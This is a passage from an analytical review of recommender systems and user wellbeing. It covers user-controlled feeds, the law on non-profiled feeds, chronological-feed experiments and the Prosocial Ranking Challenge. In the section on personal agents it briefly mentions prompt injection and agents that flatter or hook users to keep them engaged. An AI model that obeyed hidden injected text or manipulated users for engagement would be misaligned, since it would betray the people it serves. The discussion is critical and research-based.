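| Recommended films marked "Interested" | 16% | 14% |
| Recommended films already seen | 5% | 15% |

The differences in effort and in "Interested" clicks were not statistically significant. Carroll and colleagues conclude that control did not reduce engagement, but a study of 19 people could easily have missed a moderate loss. The largest gain was in expressing preferences, which is unsurprising because only one version had a text box. The gain in satisfaction and the drop in films people had already seen are more informative.

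The participants were film enthusiasts with an average age of 27. The study took 30 minutes, so it couldn't show whether they enjoyed the films or were glad to have spent an evening on them. Choosing a film is also fairly deliberate. The method has not yet been tested on a harder case, a feed that people open out of habit, where what they ask for and what they click on are more likely to conflict.

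### What other tools let people change

Several other tools give users some say over a social media feed, but they differ in how much of the ranking they open up.

| Tool | What the user can change | What has been measured |
|---|---|---|
| Bonsai (Bluesky) | Sources, written preferences, and the balance of relevance, recency and popularity | Interviews and usage logs from 15 people over a median of 11 days |
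| Alexandria (X) | Weights on up to 78 values | 12 interviews; value choices of 257 people in a ten-minute task |
| MySky (Bluesky) | Sources, time window, and weights for engagement, constructiveness and politics | Number of users |

*Bonsai* (El Malki, Monroy-Hernández and colleagues, 2025) replaces the platform's ranking entirely. The user writes what the feed is for, and a language model suggests accounts, hashtags and other sources, along with lists of what to include and limit. The user edits these suggestions, and a model scores each incoming post against them from 0 to 10. The user's own clicks don't affect the feed, though the popularity setting counts other people's likes, reposts and replies. Annotators who checked 14 of the feeds judged 70% of the posts relevant and thought 7% should have been excluded.

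Some participants were relieved that they could like or reply to a post without worrying that the feed would fill up with similar ones. But maintaining a feed took work. Four of the 15 participants kept refining theirs and thought it worth the effort, while five stopped once the feed was good enough. For the other six, the first attempt fell short, and they either abandoned it or built a different one. "I'm very lazy and I want to be more in control", one participant said. All but one of the participants were academics, who are presumably more used than most people to putting what they want into writing.

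Writing a preference down can also change it, a weakness that written requests share with surveys. One participant wanted to see less about a political conflict that was harming their mental health, but felt it was wrong to put this into words when the people living through the conflict couldn't ignore it.

In *PILOT*, Goyal, Choi and Chandrasekharan (2025) had ten people compare three levels of control over a Bluesky feed. More control did not necessarily feel like more work, and people's experience depended more on whether they could check what a change had done and fix it. Bonsai's users similarly complained that they often couldn't tell which source or instruction had brought a post into their feed.

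In *Alexandria*, Kolluri, Su and colleagues (2025) collected values from six academic lists and merged those that overlapped into a menu of 78, such as "Wisdom", "Cheerful" and "Restraint". Users choose values from the menu and give each a weight between −1 and 1. A language model rates how strongly each post expresses each chosen value (0, 1 or 2), and the post's score is the weighted sum of these ratings. The extension reorders about 70 posts at a time from X's "For You" feed, so users can promote only posts that the engagement ranking has already selected.

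In the experiment, 44 people could use all 78 values and the other 213 had only one of the six original lists. Those with the full library gave weight to about half of the values on average, and 32% of them gave weight to even the least popular one. Kolluri and colleagues take this as evidence that people need a large menu. But the weights people gave also seemed to depend on the menu. The average weight on "Equality" was 0.50 among people who had only the list containing it, and 0.07 among those with the full library. The researchers suggest that people switched to more precise values, such as "Broadminded". That is plausible, but it also means that whoever writes the menu influences the objective that users believe they are setting for themselves.

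MySky, which Stray and DiResta helped create, has the most users. *Now You Can Choose a Constructive Feed* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026) reported that more than 60,000 people were using it by the end of August 2026. Users set what share of the feed comes from accounts they follow, posts those accounts liked, familiar authors and topics, and popular posts. They also choose how heavily to weight predicted engagement relative to a "constructiveness" score, which rises with signs of reasoning, curiosity and compassion and falls with scapegoating, moral outrage and toxicity.

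This comes closer than topic settings to letting people choose the objective, because they can change the weight on engagement. But the definition of "constructive" comes from the designers and from classifiers built at Google's Jigsaw unit, not from users. The number of users shows that people want such a feed, but not how many of them move the sliders or whether they are better off for it.

Bluesky makes such experiments possible by letting outsiders write feed algorithms that other users can subscribe to. *Bluesky* (2024) counted 39,639 feeds made by 18,352 people, and 139,033 people had "liked" at least one. *Middleware for Feed Recommendation in Practice* (2026) describes the feeds as the first widely used third-party ranking software on a social network. Most users do not need to write an objective, since they can use one written by somebody whose judgement they trust.

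### Instagram's topic list

Instagram offers a simpler control to far more people. It began testing "Your Algorithm" on Reels, its short videos, in October 2025, extended it to the Explore page in April 2026 and announced it for the main feed in June (Hutchinson, 2026, *Instagram extends Your Algorithm to the main feed*). Users see a list of topics that Instagram has inferred from their activity, and can add or remove topics.

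Instagram's Your Algorithm lets users change the topics they see but not the objective. Someone who adds gardening will see more gardening posts, but cannot use the control to tell Instagram to prefer posts they would later think worthwhile over those most likely to start an argument. Adam Mosseri, head of Instagram, says users will later be able to choose "moods, vibes, or content types", according to EMARKETER's *Instagram’s Your Algorithm gives users more feed control, raising stakes for advertisers*. Asking for calm posts would be closer to setting an objective, depending on how much weight Instagram gave the request.

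El Malki and colleagues warn of "user agency theatre", where a company points to controls that few people use while its feed stays the same. The fairest test would be to compare the feeds of people who edit their list with those of similar people who do not, and see whether the difference lasts. Users of other services have reason to doubt that it would. Ars Technica's *TikTok users don't have as much agency over their FYPs* (2026) notes complaints from some TikTok users that clicking "not interested" doesn't stop similar videos from appearing.

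### How much foresight steering takes

Users can also try to train an ordinary feed by ignoring what they don't want. In *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, Shirali (2025) derives mathematically when this works. As in the two-selves model, a reflective side decides whether to engage with an item and an impulsive side decides for how long. The algorithm maximises engagement and infers the user's type from what they accept or refuse.

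Shirali gives the example of a person who wants calm music while working but also loves a singer whose songs are distracting. The singer's songs keep people listening longer, so the platform tends to play them. To change this, the listener has to refuse the songs, giving up some pleasure now for better recommendations later.

Say calm music is worth 10 to the listener each time and the singer is worth 8. Someone who refuses gets nothing this time and 10 every time after that. Someone who gives in gets 8 every time. If γ is the listener's discount factor, refusing is better when 10γ is more than 8, so γ must exceed 0.8. Shirali turns this into an effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly how many interactions ahead a person takes into account. The listener will steer the algorithm only if

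$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} > \frac{r_b}{r_b - r_a}$$

where *r_b* is the value of the better item and *r_a* the value of the tempting one. With values of 10 and 8 the threshold is 5 interactions. People who look further ahead than that train the algorithm. Everyone else accepts whatever holds them longest, and the algorithm in effect trains them.

If the singer's songs were worth 9.5, the threshold would rise to 20, though the listener would then lose only 0.5 each time they failed to steer. The threshold applies when other users' behaviour has led the algorithm to favour the tempting item. If enough people share the listener's taste, the platform plays calm music anyway.

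A small button for showing disinterest lowers the threshold, provided that pressing it costs the user a little effort. The click tells the algorithm what the listener wants, so the listener no longer has to refuse every song to make the point. The new threshold is

$$\frac{r_b - (k\,r_a - c)}{r_b - r_a}$$

where *c* is the cost of the click and *k* is how long the better item holds the user as a fraction of how long the tempting one does. If the singer holds people twice as long as calm music does (*k* = 0.5) and a click costs 1, the threshold falls from 5 interactions to 3.5. But if the singer holds them ten times as long and a click costs 0.5, it falls only to 4.85. The button therefore helps least against the most gripping content, where people presumably need it most.

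Shirali's result is purely theoretical. It assumes that people know what each item is worth to them and that the algorithm has full information about their strategy, and it leaves out creators, who may change what they make. It also keeps engagement as the algorithm's goal, so users can only give the algorithm information about themselves. CTRL-Rec changes the goal by giving a user's request its own weight in the score. The result is therefore more an objection to "not interested" buttons than to user control in general, and it gives platforms a reason to count written requests directly in the score instead of using them only to predict what will hold someone's attention.

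### How many people use the controls

At most of the platforms in the industry workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe, no more than a few percent of users actively used ranking controls other than following accounts. One platform had increased participation up to tenfold by introducing controls at sign-up, prompting users or making the buttons easier to find.

Surveys give a higher figure because they ask whether people have ever used a control. In *Fewer than half of social media users find content controls effective*, a survey by Ofcom, the British communications regulator, 26% said they had. Of those, 38% said it had improved their experience and 44% said it had made no difference. The most common reason for not using controls, given by 68% of non-users, was being happy with what they saw. Supporters of user control can fairly say that leaving a setting alone is also a choice,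 but 26% of non-users said they didn't trust the way platforms categorise content, and about a fifth of all users hadn't known that the controls existed.

Making a control easier to reach may not attract new users. In a trial described in Ofcom's *User empowerment and content control tools* (2025), participants hid more posts when the "Hide Post" button was more accessible, but the number of participants who used it did not rise. They also blocked and reported less until the designers added follow-up prompts and explained what hiding a post had done. Instagram has shown prototypes in which a pull-down gesture opens its topic list, according to The Next Web's *Instagram wants to make algorithm customisation a core part of the app* (2026). If Ofcom's finding carries over, the gesture will mostly serve people who already edit the list.

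A setting's default affects far more users than the option to change it. Cunningham and colleagues quote an internal Meta document from 2021 about an option to hide the number of likes on posts. Only 0.72% of people turned it on when it was off by default, but 35% left it on when it was on by default. This implies that 65% turned it off, so people do change a setting when the default bothers them enough. Even so, the company's choice of default decided the outcome for about a third of users.

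Users may seldom type requests either. Workshop participants thought a conversational assistant could help, because people's wishes are too varied for fixed buttons. But they doubted that users who seldom press a button would write full sentences. Those doubts date from before 2025 and may have weakened as people have got used to typing requests to chatbots.

### Letting users help design the default

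If most people keep the default, whoever chooses it sets the objective for them. Ekstrand, Razi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Recommending With, Not For* that users should take part in that choice. They say that a company's designers currently think of a change, test it on old data, perhaps show it to a few users, and then run a live experiment scored by clicks or purchases. Users are mainly test subjects in this process, and can express only what the designers' measures capture.

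Ekstrand and colleagues argue that users, creators and others affected by a recommender should be full co-designers, with a say in its goals and in how to judge whether it works. They draw on participatory design, which began in Scandinavia when researchers worked with trade unions to give workers influence over technology in their workplaces. For a feed, a group of users could choose the starting weights and decide to judge new versions by how many people regret last night's session.

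Having users help choose the default addresses the problem of low uptake, because the default also applies to people who never open the settings. It also gives a say to people whom individual controls ignore. When a user filters out all opposing views, for example, the writers of those views lose an audience but have no control over that user's feed.

Co-designing the default does compromise the original principle, however. When thirty people in a workshop choose a default for 30 million users, they are defining wellbeing for other adults, even if each user can change the default. People with the time to attend may be no more typical than Bonsai's academics. Participants will also disagree, and somebody will have to decide. If the company decides, and can drop a default that costs it revenue, co-design will be little more than a better focus group. The union projects had the backing of organised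 workers, and social media users have no equivalent.

### Agents that choose on the user's behalf

Personal agents could take over the work of steering recommendations. OpenAI's agents, called Dots, can browse the web, send email and buy things unprompted, through accounts the user connects. On December 2, 2026, OpenAI opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month, according to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026). Meta's rival agent, Muse, gained more than 10 million users in the United States and Canada in its first month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026).

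Lazar, Thorburn and colleagues (2024) argued for using agents as recommenders before either product existed, in *The Moral Case for Using Language Model Agents for Recommendation*. They argue that current recommenders encourage mass surveillance, concentrate power in platforms and treat behaviour as the only evidence of what people want. An agent could instead find and select content that matches values the user states in ordinary language. It would not need to compare one person's clicks with those of millions of others, and it would answer to the user instead of the platform. They acknowledge unsolved problems, including the cost of running such agents and prompt injection, in which someone hides text in a web page or post that the agent follows as an instruction.

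The argument depends on the agent working for the user, and an agent run by a large company might not. A request like "Find me something good to watch" specifies almost nothing, so the agent's choice depends mostly on how the developer trained it. If the developer rewards the agent for approval or for return visits, the agent will have the same problem as the feed. Shirali gives the example of a therapy chatbot that keeps people talking by validating their feelings, even when this delays their progress. Meta earns most of its revenue from advertising, which gives it a reason to care which products an agent recommends. OpenAI charges for its agents, but it still gains if subscribers come to depend on them.

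Bias would also be harder to notice in an agent's choices than in a feed. People see the bad posts they scroll past, but someone whose agent buys a kettle may never learn which kettles it passed over. One check would be to give the same request to agents from two companies and compare their choices. For social media, this works only where outside software can read and rank the posts, as on Bluesky. El Malki and colleagues point out that most mainstream platforms do not allow this.

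Regulators would have to decide whether to open platforms to outside software, and so far they have asked for simpler measures. According to the European Commission, the largest platforms in the European Union must let users turn off personalised content.

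## The case for limiting personalisation instead of redirecting it

Some critics would restrict what a recommender may infer about people, or let people turn the inference off, instead of giving the system a wellbeing objective. They reject such an objective whether the platform or the user writes it. To pursue someone's wellbeing, a company has to express it as a number and collect intimate data to estimate it. The company then decides what counts as an improvement, while still making its money from the time people spend on its platform.

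### A person as a profile

*Beyond Algorethics* (Machidon, 2025) makes a philosophical case for limiting personalisation. "Algorethics" means building ethical principles into algorithms from the start, an idea associated with Vatican AI adviser Paolo Benanti. Machidon considers it necessary but inadequate. He describes recommenders as turning the user into a mathematical function that takes in behavioural data and produces a recommendation. Methods for aligning these systems with human values still depend on objectives fixed beforehand, which may not capture the full complexity of what people care about.

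A widower might play the songs from his wedding every night and cry. A system rewarded for improving his mood would steer him toward cheerful songs. Engineers could correct this by asking other bereaved people whether they were glad, some weeks later, to have heard such songs. But the system would then be choosing his music based on how other bereaved people felt on average.

Machidon also borrows the idea of "moral deskilling" from the philosopher Shannon Vallor. Just as automation eroded manual crafts, letting software choose for people may leave them with less practice in judging for themselves. If this is right, a better recommender could make the problem worse, because its users would have less reason to look elsewhere. However, Machidon offers no measurement of the effect.

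Doctors and teachers also reduce people to numbers, through symptom scales and grades, and most people accept both as long as they can question the result. A chronological feed takes even less of a person into account than a personalised one, though its defenders can answer that nobody claims it does more. Machidon himself does not want to abolish recommenders. He thinks chronological feeds handle the volume of content poorly, and he proposes more variety in recommendations, stronger regulation and lessons in schools. He also wants platforms to detect vulnerable users, such as minors, and protect them in real time, which would require profiling them.

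### Intimate data and authority over the user

A platform that hides diet videos from people with eating disorders must work out who has one. The platform can do harm with the same inference if it pursues a different objective. Machidon cites a 2023 Amnesty International study of TikTok, which found that users who showed an interest in mental health received disproportionate amounts of distressing content, some of it romanticising self-harm. A company will still have the data if a bad quarter or a new owner leads it to change its objective.

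On this view, the safest course is not to make the inference. That has a drawback too. A feed of generally popular videos would not add diet videos for someone with an eating disorder, but it would not remove any either.

Another objection is that companies lack the authority to judge what is good for their users. A company can rank by clicks without making that judgement, but to rank by wellbeing, its staff have to decide whether, say, an evening of arguing about politics is bad for a user, and they act on the answer without asking the user. Doctors make comparable judgements, but they have training and a legal duty to the patient, who can ask for reasons or a second opinion. A user whose feed has become calmer may not know that anyone made a judgement.

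The paternalism objection is weaker when the target is what users later endorse, because their own judgement sets the standard. Limiting personalisation can also be paternalistic, since a law that banned personalised feeds would take them away from adults who like them. Letting people switch personalisation off avoids both problems, provided they know the option exists.

A new objective also leaves the advertising business unchanged. Machidon expects platforms to resist protective features that would reduce engagement. He cites an analysis by Jonathan Haidt and Zach Rausch of internal TikTok documents quoted in legal briefs. According to the analysis, executives knew about compulsive use, but addressing it was "not a priority for any other team". Lawyers choose the most damaging passages for their briefs, so these quotations are not a fair sample of views within the company. But Zuckerberg's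 reluctance to give up much of the "meaningful social interactions" metric is also evidence of such resistance.

### When a recommender should hold back

A middle option between redirecting a recommender and switching it off is to have it recommend less. Uğurel and Yabe (2026), in *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior*, work out when a system that suggests places to go should choose something safer or make no suggestion. This approach suits outings because a bad one clearly wastes a person's time, as when someone drives across town to a disappointing restaurant.

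They define the net utility of activity *k* for a particular person as

$$U_k = V_k - C_k + e_k$$

where *V* is the benefit of the activity, *C* is the cost of getting there and back in time and money, and *e* is a random term for everything the model leaves out. Ordinary recommenders, they argue, estimate something like *V* and largely ignore *C*. They propose two tests, either of which a system could apply before making a suggestion.

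The positive utility probability test asks whether the outing is likely to be better than not going out:

$$\Pr(U_k \ge 0) \ge \alpha$$

The threshold α is the confidence the system must have. The regret test asks how much worse the suggestion is likely to be than the best alternative:

$$E\left[\max_j U_j - U_k\right] \le \epsilon$$

Here ε is the largest expected regret the designer will tolerate. The system discards every activity that fails the test in use, then ranks the rest by its usual score. If no activities remain, the person chooses without a suggestion.

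An invented example shows how the tests differ. Suppose a system can recommend only a celebrated restaurant across town or a decent café nearby, and its estimates of their net utility have independent, bell-shaped errors with a standard deviation of 2.

| | Restaurant across town | Café nearby |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit | 8 | 5 |
| Travel cost | 7 | 1 |
| Expected net utility | 1 | 4 |
| Chance of being better than not going | 69% | 98% |
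| Expected regret | 3.2 | 0.2 |

An ordinary recommender suggests the restaurant because it has the larger benefit. With α at 0.6, the restaurant passes the first test and still ranks first when the system returns to its usual ranking. Either raising α to 0.8 or setting a regret limit of 1 removes it. If the café is closed that evening and α is 0.8, the system suggests nothing.

Stricter thresholds make the remaining suggestions better but also rarer. Uğurel and Yabe write the average result as

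$$\bar{U} = p\,\mu + (1-p)\,\bar{U}_{\text{own}}$$

where *p* is the probability that some suggestion passes, μ is the average net utility of the suggestions that do, and the last term is what people get by choosing for themselves. They prove that the best threshold lies somewhere between the most lenient and the most strict, assuming that the unfiltered recommender already beats people's own choices on average. If its suggestions were worse than people's own choices at every threshold, the formula would favour making none. The case for switching a recommender off therefore depends partly on how well people do without it.

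The researchers tested this on 250 simulated travellers in an artificial city, some of whom compared options carefully while others followed habit or took the first acceptable place. The recommenders learned from feedback for 59 days, and the researchers measured results on day 60. They also included an ideal recommender with perfect knowledge of each traveller's preferences.

| Policy | Average net utility | Trips worse than not going | No suggestion made | Travellers worse off than by their own choice |
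|---|---|---|---|---|
| No recommender | 0.052 | 41.5% | 100% | – |
| Ordinary recommender | 0.089 | 36.7% | 33.2% | 39.7% |
| Probability test (α = 0.6) | 0.231 | 24.8% | 62.0% | 32.2% |
| Regret test (ε = 0.94) | 0.242 | 22.8% | 45.4% | 31.3% |
| Perfect knowledge | 0.377 | 17.6% | 40.9% | 27.8% |

The ordinary recommender left almost as many travellers worse off as it helped (43.8%), and travellers who already picked the option with the highest expected utility did worse with it than without it. The regret test cut the share left worse off by about a fifth and closed about half of the gap in average utility between the ordinary recommender and perfect knowledge. But tight regret limits lowered average utility, and with α at 0.9 or above the system made no suggestions. One reason may be that the formula compares each suggestion with the best activity in the whole city, which most people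 choosing alone would never find. A strict limit can therefore block a suggestion that is better than what the person would have done.

These travellers are synthetic, and the researchers have not checked their behaviour against real individuals. The tests also address only part of the case against wellbeing objectives. They reduce harm, but they still score a person's good as a single number, and the system must learn how each user values time and money before it can determine when to make no suggestion. With little data its estimates are uncertain, so under a strict threshold a user who keeps their preferences private gets fewer suggestions rather than worse ones. A social media feed could apply the same idea by ending when nothing left is likely to be worth the user's time.

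### What the law requires

Legislators have mostly chosen a blunter method, a feed that doesn't depend on a profile. Article 38 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union to offer at least one option for each of their recommender systems that is not based on profiling. EU data protection law defines profiling as using personal data automatically to evaluate or predict things such as someone's interests or behaviour. Where a service offers several options, Article 27 requires it to let users change their choice at any time, from a place they can reach directly and easily.

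A feed without profiling does not have to be chronological. TikTok's non-profiled version of its main feed, for example, shows videos that are popular in the user's area and around the world. Article 38 also does not require platforms to make this option the default, so a platform can comply while nearly everyone stays on the personalised feed. Even people who switch may later be returned to the profiled feed. In October 2025 a district court in Amsterdam, in a case brought by the digital rights group Bits of Freedom, ordered Meta to stop doing this to Dutch users of Facebook and Instagram.

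Australia has tried to deal with the default directly. Under the plan in the Prime Minister of Australia's *My Feed, My Way* (2026), platforms must notify new and existing users over 16 and ask them to choose whether the app opens with personalised recommendations or with posts from the friends and creators they follow. Consultation on the draft law, the Australian Government's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026), ran for two weeks in September. Parliament passed the law on November 25 (Smalley, *Australia passes tough legislation requiring big tech to preempt foreseeable harms*, 2026). The law also requires yearly risk assessments and covers design features such as endless scrolling.

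The vote did not change anyone's feed straight away. According to GeekRadar's *Australia’s online safety vote puts the default social feed in users’ hands* (2026), the vote gave the communications minister power to decide which services must offer the choice and how the controls will work. Her department is consulting on those rules. The wider duty of care takes effect after 12 months, and the maximum penalty for breaching it is A$109.2 million or 5% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is greater.

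The Australian plan determines only which accounts supply the posts in a feed, though people often describe it as a return to chronological feeds. As GeekRadar points out, it does not specify how the platform orders those posts or what data the app collects. A company could rank posts from followed accounts by predicted engagement, using everything it has learned about the user. Unless the rules prevent this, the choice will give users some control over their feeds but little extra privacy.

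Much will also depend on which feed people get if they dismiss the notification without answering, and the government's announcement does not specify this. Campaigners had wanted platforms to start everyone on chronological posts from accounts they follow, with recommendations only for those who ask. Pearlman (2026) reported in *Australia unveils landmark Bill to let social media users opt out* that most experts also preferred an opt-in system. Meta's experience with hidden like counts suggests that the default could make a large difference.

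In the United States, change has come through the courts. In its 2026 settlement with almost all of the state attorneys general, Meta agreed to new features and settings for teenagers. DiResta and Kramer contrast this with the company's long-standing position that making its apps meaningfully safer would break them. The settlement is good evidence that Meta can change its apps when refusing becomes expensive. Separate tests are needed to find out whether the changes improve teenagers' mood, sleep or symptoms.

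### What happened when researchers switched the ranking off

The largest published test took place around the 2020 US presidential election. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues worked with Meta to study about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users who had agreed to take part (*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, 2023). For three months, a randomly chosen group on each platform saw posts in reverse chronological order while the others kept the usual ranking.

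People with chronological feeds spent about a fifth less time on Facebook and about a tenth less on Instagram, and they liked and commented less. Those on Instagram spent more time on TikTok and YouTube instead. Facebook users saw less uncivil content and more from moderate friends. But users of both platforms saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, with the latter rising by more than two-thirds on Facebook. The chronological feeds had no detectable effect on polarisation, political knowledge or the other main attitudes measured.

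In a 2024 letter to *Science*, Bagchi and colleagues pointed out that Meta had introduced emergency measures against misinformation during the experiment. Those measures changed the ranked feed used for comparison, so a chronological feed might do better on misinformation when compared with Meta's ordinary ranking.

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) did find an effect on attitudes. In 2023, the researchers randomly assigned nearly 5,000 active US users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks. People who moved from the chronological to the algorithmic feed became more engaged and shifted toward conservative positions on several issues, including policy priorities and the war in Ukraine. Their party identification and their feelings about the other party did not change significantly.

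Moving people the other way, from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one, had no comparable effect. The researchers found that this was likely because the algorithm had led users to follow some of the conservative activists it promoted, and they kept following them after it was turned off. This complicates a remedy like Australia's, because a user who wants a fresh start may also have to change which accounts they follow.

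These experiments support the claim that chronological feeds reduce use, but both teams designed them to study politics, so they provide little evidence about mood or life satisfaction. They also changed the feeds of only a small share of users. A law covering every large platform would leave people fewer personalised feeds to switch to, which might reduce use further. It would also give publishers a reason to post more often, since the newest post goes to the top.

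### Instagram's figures and the "false choice"

Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, opposed the Australian plan at a press briefing in September 2026. He said that when people switch off recommendations, engagement can fall by up to 50% and their satisfaction drops sharply (Constantin, 2026, *Instagram’s head says engagement falls by half without the algorithm*). He also said that chronological feeds get "overwhelmed with content from companies, brands, and publishers".

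Mosseri has an interest in the outcome because Meta sells advertising against the time people spend. His 50% figure is a maximum, and engagement can include likes and comments as well as time, so it may be consistent with the roughly 10% fall in time spent on Instagram in 2020. Supporters of the law may see lower engagement as a benefit. In *Will removing algorithmic sorting improve social media?*, Hutchinson (2026) suggests that less scrolling could be a net gain for society, even if it is bad for the platforms.

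The fall in satisfaction is harder to dismiss. If people like the feed less, using it less does not by itself show that they are better off. But outsiders can't weigh the satisfaction scores until Instagram publishes them, along with how it chose the people it surveyed and when it surveyed them. In the Twitter audit by Milli and colleagues, participants only slightly preferred the algorithm's picks to chronological tweets, which gives some reason for doubt.

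Mosseri's argument is stronger for brands and publishers. Constantin replies that professional accounts post so much because the ranked feed rewarded them for it. That may be how the habit began, but ordering posts by time rewards volume even more directly. DiResta and Kramer make the same complaint about chronological feeds from the opposite side of the argument, and add that they make it hard to discover interesting people outside one's own network. A platform could reduce the reward for volume without profiling anyone, for example by showing no more than two posts a day from each account.

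Moehring and colleagues say that choosing between today's default feeds and feeds with no personalisation is a "false choice", because a platform could personalise for long-term value instead. This is a good argument against banning personalisation but a weaker one against letting users switch it off. Moehring and colleagues themselves want platforms to offer several recommenders and let users choose among them.

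The reply also depends on somebody being able to check whether a company is pursuing long-term value. Anyone can verify that a feed is chronological by reading the times on the posts, but verifying that a company has optimised for users' considered preferences takes a year-long holdout and an outside auditor, and even then the effects on wellbeing may be too small to detect. Moehring and colleagues accept a version of this point for children. They say minors should by default get recommendations designed for their long-term value, but that a platform that doesn't know enough about what is valuable to them should fall back on a feed without personalisation.

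## What happened when feeds were re-ranked for people's good

Few experiments have changed what a feed promotes and then measured whether its users were better off. In the Twitter audit by Milli and colleagues, nobody used the alternative feed over time, and the chronological-feed experiments removed ranking instead of improving it. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest test of new rankings so far. It defines "prosocial" content as informative, constructive or likely to help people on opposite political sides understand each other.

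The researchers randomly assigned 9,386 adult users of Facebook, Reddit and X in the United States to one of five new rankers or to a control group that kept the platforms' own ranking. The experiment ran from September 2024 to February 2025, spanning the presidential election. Participants installed a Chrome extension. When they opened a feed, the extension sent the text of the first posts (usually 50) to the researchers' server, which could reorder, remove or add posts before the person saw them. The server took half a second to reply to everyone, including the control group, so that differences in loading time wouldn't distort the comparison.

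### How the five rankers chose posts

The researchers picked two of the rankers themselves. The other three won a competition judged by academics.

*Uprank Bridging* used classifiers from Google's Jigsaw unit that score a post or comment for reasoning, personal stories, affinity, compassion, respect and curiosity. It averaged the six scores and put the highest first. *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* started from the same average and subtracted two others:

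$$\text{score} = B - \tfrac{1}{2}P - \tfrac{1}{2}T$$

Here *B* is the bridging average. *P* covers divisive persuasion, such as fearmongering, stereotyping and moral outrage, and *T* covers toxicity, insults, threats and attacks on someone's identity. Suppose a well-argued but insulting post has a *B* of 0.5, a *P* of 0.4 and a *T* of 0.6, while a mild family anecdote has a *B* of 0.3 and 0.05 on the other two. The first ranker puts the insulting post higher. The second scores it 0.5 − 0.2 − 0.3 = 0 and the anecdote 0.25, so it puts the anecdote higher. Both rankers moved posts by an average of about 30% of the list's length, or 15 places in a list of 50.

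The other three rankers brought in posts from outside the feed:

- *Diverse Approval* replaced every post about politics or social issues with one that a language model expected both an average Republican and an average Democrat to find valuable, interesting and engaging. If such posts made up less than 15% of the feed, it added more.
- *Challenging Stereotypes* replaced the most political fifth of posts, mainly with ones that cut against what people expect of each side, such as a prominent conservative supporting a Democratic politician. It filtered out outrage bait and conspiracy theories.
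- *Add News* removed nothing. It inserted posts from 95 news outlets with high reliability ratings, matched to the topics in each person's past feed, up to 15% of the day's posts.

### Less polarisation and a slightly worse experience

The researchers surveyed participants when they signed up, again just before the election, and again just before the inauguration in January. Affective polarisation is how much more warmly people feel toward their own party than toward the other one. The experience score combines four questions about whether, in the past two weeks on each platform, people had a meaningful connection with someone, learned something useful, saw something that affected them badly, or saw something they thought bad for the world. For wellbeing they used the WHO-5 questionnaire, which is closer to a measure of mood than of life satisfaction. It asks how often in the past two weeks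 a person felt cheerful, calm and active, woke up rested, and had a daily life full of things that interested them.

| Ranker | Polarisation (SD) | Reported experience (SD) | Wellbeing (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.006 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042* | −0.016 | +0.003 |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | −0.013 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | +0.013 |
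| Add News | −0.044* | −0.068* | −0.016 |
| All five together | −0.027* | −0.038* | −0.003 |

An asterisk marks a result that is statistically significant at the 5% level.

Polarisation fell slightly. On a feeling thermometer from 0 to 100, the gap between people's feelings for the two parties narrowed by about 1.5 degrees. That gap has been widening by about 0.6 degrees a year in the United States, so this would undo roughly two and a half years of the trend. About half of the change seems to have come from people cooling toward their own party, which not everyone would count as an improvement. Trust in other people in general also rose by 1.7 points out of 100.

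People's experience worsened by about as little as polarisation fell, but the evidence that it worsened is stronger. Stray and colleagues named ten primary outcomes in advance, and with that many, one may look significant by chance. A strict correction for this would require a p-value below 0.005. The p-values calculated from the published standard errors are about 0.02 for polarisation and 0.002 for experience, so only the change in experience meets that threshold.

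Stray and colleagues don't know why two of the rankers made things worse. They suggest that news can be depressing, that people dislike having their preconceptions contradicted, and that the rankers may have replaced posts from accounts people valued. The last suggestion fits the results poorly, since *Add News* replaced nothing and still had the largest drop, while *Diverse Approval* replaced all political posts and had the smallest. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, a summary for general readers, adds that the team had no real chance to try the rankers on users first. A company would normally run such a trial, which might have caught the problem.

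Use fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.20 on Reddit, and rose by 0.32 on X. Through the extension, participants averaged only about five and a half minutes a day on Facebook, three on X and less than two on Reddit, so time on X rose by about a tenth. Stray and colleagues conclude that a platform's current ranking isn't always the best one for business, so a healthier feed need not hurt business. However, the supplement gives almost exactly the same numbers for all five rankers together as for the two bridging rankers alone, which suggests that one set is an error. A simple average of the five separate results gives −0.29 minutes on Facebook, −0.12 on Reddit and +0.13 on X. Not every ranker increased time on X, and *Diverse Approval* reduced it by half a minute.

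### How large a benefit the study could have missed

The five rankers together had an estimated effect on wellbeing of −0.003 SD (standard error 0.019), so the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.04 to +0.03 SD. At the top of that range, a person at the median would move up to about the 51st percentile. The estimates for single rankers are less precise. *Challenging Stereotypes*, for example, could have raised wellbeing by nearly 0.07 SD.

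An experiment this precise has an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of about 0.05 SD. If the true effect were 0.03 SD, the experiment would miss it about two times in three. The study's preregistration, *Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, 2024), lists mental health first among its primary outcomes but doesn't state the smallest effect the team hoped to detect. A much more precise study would be hard for academics to run. The team screened more than 250,000 people to find its participants and spent over $400,000 on recruitment, and halving the width of the interval would take about four times as many participants.

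Participants also had little exposure to the re-ranked feeds. The extension worked only on desktop computers, while most people use social media mainly on their phones. About half of the participants said they spent more than 90 minutes a day on social media, but the extension recorded an average of eight or nine minutes a day across the three sites. If re-ranking everything a person saw would raise wellbeing by 0.06 SD, and the benefit were proportional to exposure, re-ranking a tenth of it would raise wellbeing by 0.006 SD, which no study of this size could detect. The null result is therefore good evidence that these rankers did little for people as they were used in the study, but weak evidence about the effect of re-ranking everything people see.

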